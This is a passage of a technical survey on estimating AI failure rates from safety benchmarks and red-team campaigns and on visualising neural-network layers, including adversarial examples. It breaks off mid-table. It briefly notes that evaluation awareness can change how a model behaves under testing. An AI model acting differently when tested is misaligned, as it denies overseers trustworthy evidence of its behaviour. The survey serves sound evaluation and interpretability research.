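Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If an old model fails on 1% of requests and a new one on 0.5%, AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement, and HarmBench, with 400 requests, has an 18.7% chance. The largest suite, a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, has a 59.3% chance. Evaluators would need about 3,679 requests for each model to have an 80% chance. So a company that reports no significant difference between two models on one of these suites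 has learned little about whether their failure rates differ.

Size is the only fact about each suite that these calculations use. Kaur assumed failure rates based on published estimates and applied the same rates to suites that measure different things. XSTest, for example, measures needless refusals, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The exact percentages depend on these assumptions, but the contrast between common and rare failures does not. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained in a medical journal in 1983 how to interpret a count of zero. Kaur's contribution is to work out what this implies for decisions about releasing AI models.

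### What a failed attack is worth

The same reasoning applies to red teaming, except that each trial is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the previous answer has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. A second trial would require a different expert, or at least a fresh start.

Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, because 90% of acceptable models would withstand it but only 10% of unsafe ones would. According to Kaur, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 requests without a failure to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of requests and acceptable models on 0.05%.

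Now suppose another team's campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5, and five failed campaigns divide them by about 7.6. If the success rate were 90% for both kinds of model, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. The evidence from a failed attack therefore depends on the gap between the success rates for unsafe and acceptable models, so one rate is not enough to interpret it.

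Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations and did not measure them. To estimate the attack's success rate on unsafe models, testers have to run it on a model they know is unsafe. Developers often build such models, but Kaur found that they almost never publish the resulting rate. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because testers first need a model they know is acceptable.

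### Similar prompts count for less

Test authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse nine rewordings of it, and the ten refusals are weaker evidence than refusals of ten unrelated requests. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group. Every prompt counts in full if ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single prompt if ρ is 1. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as 520 ÷ 1.9, or about 274, independent prompts, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1% instead of 0.58%. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they count as about 153. Kaur recommends the formula only as a rough guide and prefers a statistical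 model that includes the correlation directly.

The amount of repetition differs greatly between tests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checks its own 200 harmful queries for near-duplicates. These all came from one source, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, and the 200 queries amounted to 162 distinct ones. Treating the 200 as independent makes the margin of error too narrow by a factor of 1.11, which is a minor problem. AdvBench is much more repetitive. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that, by a strict measure of similarity, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are nearly identical to another prompt. By a looser measure, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from a set of school mathematics problems. The limit of 0.57% for a clean result on AdvBench is therefore too low.

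Several answers to the same prompt are not independent either. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, so the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

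### Tests that resemble use

Even a million independent prompts without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in use unless they resemble what users will send. The X-ray classifier that fails on every scan from one hospital would have a perfect record in a test without that hospital's scans. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) states that statistical testing of software requires testers to pick each input with the probability it has in real operation. Realistic prompts may still not be enough for language models, because evaluation awareness can change how a model behaves.

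Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were a little over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This would be a serious defect in a test of everyday behaviour, but it is less clearly a defect in a test of resistance to misuse, because the collection contains mostly ordinary conversations and real attacks may look quite different. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

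### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

An assessor who knows the operational profile can correct a test whose mix of inputs is wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate

overall failure rate = sum over all regions of (probability of the region × failure rate in the region)

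Suppose 99% of a hospital's X-rays come from its main scanner and 1% from an old portable one. The classifier gets 1 in 10,000 of the main scanner's images wrong and 5% of the portable one's:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000099 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0006

The portable scanner produces 1% of the images and 83% of the errors. A random test of 1,000 images would include only about ten from that scanner and would have a 55% chance of finding no errors. A separate test of 300 portable images would produce about 15 errors, and the assessor could weight the resulting error rate by the scanner's 1% share of images. The profile can also change while the network stays the same. If the portable scanner's share increases to 5%, the overall failure rate rises to 0.26%, more than four times as high.

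With two scanners, the assessor knows the regions in advance. Zhao and colleagues wanted a method that finds the regions from the data. They tested it on a small problem from the company Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. They measured the smallest distance between points with different labels and divided the square into 62,500 cells slightly smaller than that distance, so that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimated the probability of an input falling in each cell from the density of data points around it, and the cell's failure rate by running the network on random points inside it.

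The unweighted average failure rate over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting by the profile raised it to 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common. The upper confidence limit was only slightly higher and also rounds to 0.49%.

That precision is misleading, since the network got 1.80% of its test points wrong. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent real use. If so, the test error already estimates the same failure rate. One likely reason for the gap is that the method treats the network's majority answer as correct in cells without data, so a cell where the network is consistently wrong counts as nearly faultless. The confidence limit accounts for random sampling error but not for a mistaken assumption of this kind.

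Images make the method much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues compressed each photograph to 16 numbers and examined only the 23,000 most probable cells, which took nearly seven seconds each. The estimated failure rate was 23.4%, higher than the test error of 8.5% because it also counts mistakes on slightly altered versions of the images. They give no confidence limit for the estimated failure rate. They list open problems, including how to estimate a profile for images at all and how to get correct labels for so many new inputs.

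Researchers have since extended the idea to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the engineers' definition of reliability to a model's next *n* tasks. Its method does not cover agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools, because those agents' failures are not independent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies operational profiles to workflows with several agents and sorts the inputs by features that predict difficulty, such as task type and available evidence. A short usage log is a poor guide to future use, so the paper's calculation covers a range of possible profiles rather than just one.

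### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago. An often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

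Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

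Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who has watched a system run without failure for a time *t*₀ and knows nothing else about it. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

Others have cited the paper for a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. In a short article written 20 years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do, and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the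 results is correct. The same is true of language models. By the rule of three, it takes three billion clean answers to show that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. A developer might generate that many, but they would be weak evidence if the grader missed the harm being tested for.

Failures that rare can matter for language models because so many people use them. A test with one answer per prompt can miss these failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

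Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They took answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

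In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to check, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. The events in that setting were certain tokens appearing in the output, not dangerous actions by an agent. The two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and an estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

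Both techniques estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that a harmless rewording could change that rate by several orders of magnitude, so an assessor still needs a representative set of prompts. Both techniques also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

### What earlier evidence can save

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Its design, earlier simulations or the record of similar products may give them some confidence, which Bayesian statistics can combine with the test results. But an assessor can seldom justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious approach, now known as conservative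 Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its target", and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that belief.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the approach to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A tester with no prior evidence needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse. This figure again comes from the rule of three (3 ÷ 0.0000000109).

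Suppose instead that the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car just misses the required safety level. The odds in favour of the safe car are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to raise the odds by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, or 476 million miles. Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the testing to a quarter of the classical requirement, but weak prior evidence makes the requirement stricter than the classical one.

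The reduction in testing is only as well justified as the initial confidence. In a car, that confidence might rest partly on a simple backup system that stops the vehicle without using machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that testing adds little when the target is very ambitious. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure must practically believe that claim before the test begins. Similarly, in conservative Bayesian inference, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the target in the assessor's original belief.

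Updates also reduce the saving. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles and its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a fatality. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, more than the old version did. AI companies replace their models every few months, and Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show that a newer model can be worse in some respects, so it is hard to justify high confidence that a new model is at least as safe as the old one.

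Developers can also limit the damage a system could do while they gather evidence about its safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer deploys a system in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to support moving to the next.

All these calculations become less favourable when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and who wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. At first, each clean test raises the assessor's confidence. But if the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that successes tend to come in long runs, a long enough series of clean tests lowers that confidence. The tests may have been too easy, or the program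 that checks the results may be missing failures, and both explanations become more plausible as the perfect record grows. The decline does not occur if the system might be free of faults, as a simple shutdown program for a nuclear reactor could be. Salako and Zhao do not think anyone can expect this of driving software based on machine learning.

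## How pictures of internal layers are made

Engineers use layer visualisation to look for where in a network errors arise, which they can't learn from a failure rate, however well estimated. A single photograph produces over three million activations in the first layer of VGG16 alone, so any picture of them that a person can take in has to discard or summarise nearly all of these numbers. The main kinds of picture differ in what information they keep.

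### Displaying activations directly

The simplest method is to show the activations directly. A program runs one image through the network and draws each channel of a layer as a small greyscale map, brighter where the activation is higher. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released a tool that does this live for every layer of a convolutional network, for instance on webcam video. They found that watching the maps change helped them build an intuition for how such networks work. ARRK's program for car makers does much the same with video.

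The maps become coarser in deeper layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network that turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 maps of 14 by 14, one per channel, so each number corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. To see what a channel responds to, they enlarge its map, keep the parts of the photograph where the map's values are above a threshold, and black out the rest. If only the wheels remain visible in many car photographs, the channel probably detects wheels. The user chooses the threshold, and a lower one would leave more of each car visible.

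A direct display shows where a channel responds, but not what causes the response there or whether later layers use it.

Visualisation methods need some adjustment for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and represent each patch as a list of numbers that every layer updates. A common way to interpret a feature is to collect the images that activate it most strongly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that features in early layers often respond to only a few patches, and sometimes to just one, so showing the whole image is uninformative. It shows the patches that activate the feature most strongly instead.

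Attention maps show how much each patch of an image draws on the others, but they can contain artefacts. In some newer vision transformers, a few patches develop unusually large activations, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes research linking these activations to artefacts in the maps. A patch may therefore look bright in such a map even if its content did not matter.

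### Building an image that excites a unit

Feature visualisation keeps the network fixed and changes the image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The program looks for the image *x* that will

maximise *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

Here *a* is the unit's activation, *R* is a penalty for unnatural images and λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. The program starts from random noise, computes the gradient of this expression with respect to every pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the expression, and repeats. PGD works in nearly the same way, but it increases the network's error and must keep the altered image close to an original.

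Without a penalty, the resulting image is usually useless. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responded to strongly. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples. The patterns seem to come partly from layers that skip or pool positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

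The choice of penalty can change what the picture appears to show. Take a row of four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a unit that detects stripes:

*a*(*x*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₄

The stripe detector's strongest stimulus is white, black, white, black, with an activation of 2. Let *R* be the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which is 3 for the stripes. A picture's score is its activation minus λ*R*. With λ = 0.4, the stripes score 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.8 and are still the best picture. With λ = 0.6, they score 0.2, while one white pixel followed by three black ones scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This picture has a single edge, so a viewer would mistake the stripe detector for an edge detector. If λ is above 1, the best picture is uniform.

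Olah and colleagues compare several remedies for the noise. Penalising total variation or blurring the image suppresses fine patterns, but also real edges. Shifting, rotating or resizing the image at random before each step favours patterns that still excite the unit after these changes. The image can also be built with a generator, a second network trained on real photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is hard to tell which parts of them come from the generator.

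A program can also describe the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues note that this changes the path the program takes, and therefore which of many local optima it reaches, but not which images are optimal.

The program can maximise the activation of one position in a channel, a whole channel or a whole layer, or it can maximise the score for a class. For classes, Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising the raw score than by maximising the probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to remove the evidence for other classes.

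Even a clear picture may show only part of what activates a unit. The picture generated for one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs from the dataset that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so no single description fits it.

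### Feature visualisation since 2025

Recent work still uses many of these tools. *SALVE* (2025) penalises total variation and large pixel values, and applies random transformations at every step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one method to the intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and also uses it to generate adversarial examples.

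*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports more success with building images from waves than with using penalties. Its method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at the level found in typical images and adjusts only how the waves line up. The paper applies MACO to a vision transformer called FlexViT. It also creates images that reproduce the network's activations for a given photograph, to see which parts of the photograph the network keeps.

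*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images, instead of maximising the activation of the class or unit being visualised. The real images are random examples of the class or, for an internal unit, the image fragments that activate it most.

The program sorts each channel's activations in a real image and in the generated image, then compares them rank by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in the real image, because the pattern it detects occurs once. A generated image that repeats the pattern everywhere might have 3, 4, 5 and 5. The mean squared difference is (9 + 16 + 16 + 0) ÷ 4 = 10.25. The program changes the generated image to reduce this difference, whereas maximising the activation would have favoured the repetition.

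Görgün and colleagues checked how often a classifier recognised the intended class in the pictures. They used both the network they were visualising and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The comparison included DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations but does not work on vision transformers.

| Pictures | Made from ResNet50, recognised by ResNet50 | Made from ResNet50, recognised by CLIP | Made from the transformer ViT-L-16, recognised by CLIP |
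|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, as in Olah and colleagues | 21.3% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | 64.8% |

Participants in a 58-person study also described VITAL's pictures more accurately than those of the other methods. Some of this advantage comes from the method steering each picture towards real examples of the class. CLIP recognised the transformer's VITAL pictures slightly more often than real photographs, which suggests that the pictures are clear. Separate tests are needed to establish whether such pictures faithfully show what the network does.

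### Heat maps of what drove an answer

An attribution map colours the parts of an input that are said to have produced a particular answer. The quickest version colours each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The gradient measures the effect of a small change to a pixel, which can differ greatly from the pixel's contribution to the score. For example, if the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) and both pixels are 1, the total inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and both gradients are zero. The gradient map is blank, although blacking out both pixels would lower the score from 1 to 0.

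Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as an amount of relevance and passes it backwards through the layers to the pixels. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, each calculated as the input's activation times its weight. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

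The basic rule gives very large values when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so the two inputs would receive 60 and −58. Practical versions change the rule to prevent this, so the picture depends partly on the version. AttnLRP, from 2024, adapts the method to the attention layers of transformers.

LRP can also show which of a network's active units influence later units. Görgün and colleagues used it to trace a unit in ResNet50 that detects ears back to two units in an earlier block. One was active on the ears and the other on the background. A direct display would have shown both as active, but LRP showed that only the first had much relevance to the ear detector.

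Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes a coarser map from the channels of one convolutional layer. For each channel *k*, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight *w*ₖ. It then adds up the weighted channel maps *A*ₖ and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat map = ReLU(*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

Suppose a layer of the X-ray classifier has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The first has an activation of 1 at the top left, the second has 2 at the bottom right, and all other activations are zero. The channels' weights for "pneumonia" are 0.5 and −0.2, respectively.

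| Position | First channel × 0.5 | Second channel × −0.2 | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The program enlarges this grid to the size of the X-ray, and the doctor sees one bright area at the top left. The evidence against pneumonia at the bottom right is not shown. An X-ray without that evidence would give the same picture, although its four sums would add up to 0.5 instead of 0.1. Many programs also rescale the map so that the brightest point is always red, which hides whether the evidence is strong or weak. Plotting the sums before the ReLU, or making a second map for "no pneumonia", can show the missing evidence.

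Enlarging the map also makes it look more precise than it is. On a 64 by 64 X-ray, each of the four cells covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth colours between them come from interpolation.

### Maps of a whole layer

The pictures so far concern one unit or one answer. To see how a layer arranges many inputs, researchers record the activations of all its units for each image and plot each image as a dot. A layer with 512 units gives each image 512 coordinates, which a program has to reduce to two so that the image can be plotted on a page.

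Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions in which the points vary most and plots each point by its position along them. The plot leaves out differences in all other directions. Two images are at least as far apart in the layer as their dots are on the plot, but dots that touch may belong to very different images.

t-SNE and UMAP try to keep neighbours together instead. t-SNE turns distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves the dots until the probabilities on the page match as well as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the dots to preserve those links. Both are good at revealing clusters. The size of a cluster and the distance between clusters mean much less, and they can change with the settings.

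Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose four images each excite a different unit with an activation of 1. Every pair is then √2, or about 1.41, apart, but four dots on a flat page can't all be the same distance from each other. If the dots form a square with sides of 1.41, its diagonals are 2, so two of the six pairs look farther apart than the rest.

An activation atlas combines such a map with feature visualisation. The program collects activations from a large number of images, projects them onto a page and lays a grid over the result. It then averages the activations in each cell and builds an image for each average. The atlas gives an overview of what a layer distinguishes. However, if the projection puts two unlike groups in one cell, their average may be an activation that no real input produces.

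Li and colleagues used t-SNE to compare attacked images. Images that the network mistook for the same class formed large clusters, which contained smaller clusters of images with the same true class. The layer evidently keeps some information about each image's true class. This conclusion depends on which dots are neighbours, which t-SNE preserves fairly well, and not on the distances between clusters.

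### Comparing clean and attacked inputs

An attacked image and its original look the same, but the model gives different answers for them, so their activations must diverge somewhere between input and output. Researchers have looked for that point using most of the kinds of picture described above.

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues compared heat maps for every convolutional layer of VGG-16. They picked five ImageNet images from each of 1,000 categories and found adversarial examples for 48% of them. As a control, they added random noise with the same average and spread as the adversarial change. They then measured the cosine similarity between each altered image's heat maps and those of its original. Cosine similarity is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that don't overlap.

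Random noise changed the heat maps somewhat, and adversarial noise changed them more. The difference was largest in the first layers of the fourth and fifth blocks. Both kinds of noise generally had larger effects in deeper layers. Some change is normal for any altered image, so using random noise as a control makes this a better experiment than comparing only clean and attacked images.

The further claim that an attack needs to "compromise" only a few layers is weaker. Renkhoff and colleagues call a layer compromised if its heat map changes by more than the median change under random noise. By that definition, random noise compromises each layer about half the time. Adversarial examples did so about 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the strength of the attack, and the lower figure is no higher than the rate for random noise. Some examples fooled the network without compromising any layer,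 so the heat maps did not show what caused those errors.

Another reason for caution is that reducing the adversarial noise to a quarter of its strength changed the heat maps about as much as doubling it, which is hard to explain. The researchers also call their maps Grad-CAM, but their formula uses the sign of the loss gradient with respect to a layer's weights, which is a different calculation.

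*Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) draws each image as a line through the layers. At each layer, UMAP reduces the image's activations to one number, which sets the height of the line. The program aligns the layers so that groups of similar images stay at similar heights, and shows a sample of ordinary images in the background for comparison.

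The first network had four convolutional layers and classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, which a PGD attack reduced to 1.6%. In one example, the network misclassified an attacked 0 as a 9. The lines for the original and attacked images stayed close through the second layer and separated at the third. By the fourth, the attacked image's line was among those for the nines. The third layer's responses suggested that the attack had strengthened responses to vertical strokes on the right and weakened responses to curves on the lower left.

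The second network, MobileNetV2, correctly classified a photograph of a giant panda with 93% confidence. After an attack, it classified the panda as a kelpie, a breed of dog, with 99% confidence. Because the network has 157 layers, the researchers first plotted only 11. The lines separated between blocks 14 and 15, so they then plotted the layers in between. They report this kind of sudden separation in all their experiments.

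The separation point is a good place to start looking for an error, but the error may have begun earlier, because a small difference in an early layer can grow until it becomes visible in a late one. Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that the units that change most may not be responsible for the wrong answer. In the digit example, three units changed a lot in ways that seemed unrelated to the confusion between 0 and 9. The height of a line has no meaning by itself, and the plot depends on representative background images.

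### Ranking the vulnerable units

Li and colleagues studied only the last convolutional layer, where they could measure each unit's effect more directly. In their networks, a class score is the sum of each unit's average activation times a weight, plus a constant. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 therefore adds 1 to the score. They ranked units by how much this contribution differs between images of the original class and attacked images that the network assigns to the wrong class.

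They tried this on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 8,200 of 10,000 test images correctly. A PGD attack with the usual limit of 8/255 fooled it on all of those 8,200 images. When an attack turned a plane into a car, units 476 and 214 were affected most. Unit 476 normally responds to the wheels of planes, but it responded to almost nothing in the attacked images. Unit 214 normally responds to the wheels of cars, but it responded to the wheels of the plane. When an attack turned a car into a plane, the two units swapped roles.

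A second ranking starts from the image. The program copies one small region at a time from the attacked image into the original, records how much the confidence changes, and then looks for units that respond to the most sensitive regions. This ranking picked out unit 403, whose contribution was almost the same before and after an attack that changed the classification from cat to dog. The unit's response had moved from the cat's face to its feet, which the first ranking could not detect.

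The team also tried the tool on a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. When the attack made the network mistake images of boxing rings for martial arts gyms, it suppressed a unit that responded to the ropes and excited one that responded to the people.

The contributions in the first ranking are calculated exactly, but the labels "wheel" and "rope" are the researchers' interpretation of selected pictures. One of the two outside experts who tried the tool suggested testing this interpretation directly by pasting a car's wheels onto a plane to see how the network reacts. The other wanted to hide the wheels during training so that the network would learn other features of cars. Li and colleagues acknowledge that swapping one region at a time misses the combined effect of several regions.

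### Turning layers into a reliability score

A person can't inspect plots for every input a system receives. In the doctoral thesis *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, Manovi (2026) turns the same kind of layer-by-layer comparison into a number that a program can check.

The method compresses the activations of each selected layer by projecting them onto the main directions of the layer's weights. In one layer of a small VGG network, nine of 1,024 directions were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1% of the original. The program then groups the compressed activations of the training images into clusters and records how often each class occurs in each cluster. For a new image, it finds the nearest clusters in each layer and uses their class frequencies to produce a set of class probabilities, which Manovi calls a "peephole".

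The peepholes are placed side by side to form a picture with one row per class and one column per layer. Evidence for the final answer usually builds up from left to right. The program compares this picture with a typical one for the class the network has chosen. Suppose that at some layer, images of cats typically get probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". An ordinary cat image with 0.8 and 0.2 has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to this pattern. A dog image that an attack has altered so that the network classifies it as a cat might have 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a similarity of 0.35. The consistency score combines the similarities from all the selected layers.

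Manovi tested the score on VGG16 and on a vision transformer, ViT-B16, both trained on CIFAR-100. The table compares the score with the network's own confidence. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, which would be 0.5 if scores were assigned at random.

| Bad cases to detect | VGG16, consistency | VGG16, confidence | ViT-B16, consistency | ViT-B16, confidence |
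|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on ordinary images | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Mildest corruption | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Most severe corruption | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| PGD attack | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| BIM attack (similar to PGD) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

For ordinary mistakes, the network's confidence is slightly more useful than the consistency score and needs no extra computation. The consistency score is better for corrupted images and for seven of the eight combinations of attack and network. Its advantage is largest against PGD and BIM, which leave the network very confident in its wrong answer. On VGG16, attacked images tended to get higher confidence than clean ones, so the AUC for confidence is below 0.5. Another detector, which models the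 activations of each class, did better than the consistency score in some tests, including PGD and DeepFool on the transformer.

The calculation adds about 2.6 milliseconds per image for VGG16 and 1.5 for the transformer on a powerful graphics processor. Manovi also intends the method for small onboard computers. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) applies the same three steps to networks that monitor satellite data, where the clusters correspond to features an operator can interpret.

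Manovi's pictures don't entirely agree with those of Cantareira and colleagues. In the digit network, attacked images ended up among ordinary images of the wrong class. In Manovi's vision transformer example, the deeper layers no longer resembled the typical pattern for the class the network chose. The networks differ, but the method may also matter, because reducing a layer to one number can easily hide such a mismatch.

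A high consistency score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In tests on a single layer, Manovi found wrong answers that the activations fully supported, which can happen when the network has learned to treat two classes as alike. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the reported figures don't show how well the score would work against an adaptive attack, which would also try to keep the layers consistent.

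## Whether a layer picture describes what the network does

A picture of a network's layers can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. An edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines the bird in a photograph without using a neural network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that such outlines look strikingly like some popular attribution maps. Someone who already expects the network to rely on the bird could easily accept either picture as an explanation.

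### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that an attribution map should change when the network loses what it learned. Their program uses the trained network to make a map for an image, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and makes a new map for the same image. It then repeats this for each earlier layer in turn, back to the first. If the final map looks the same as the original, it can't have depended on anything the network learned. They ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and on small networks that recognise digits or clothes.

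| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
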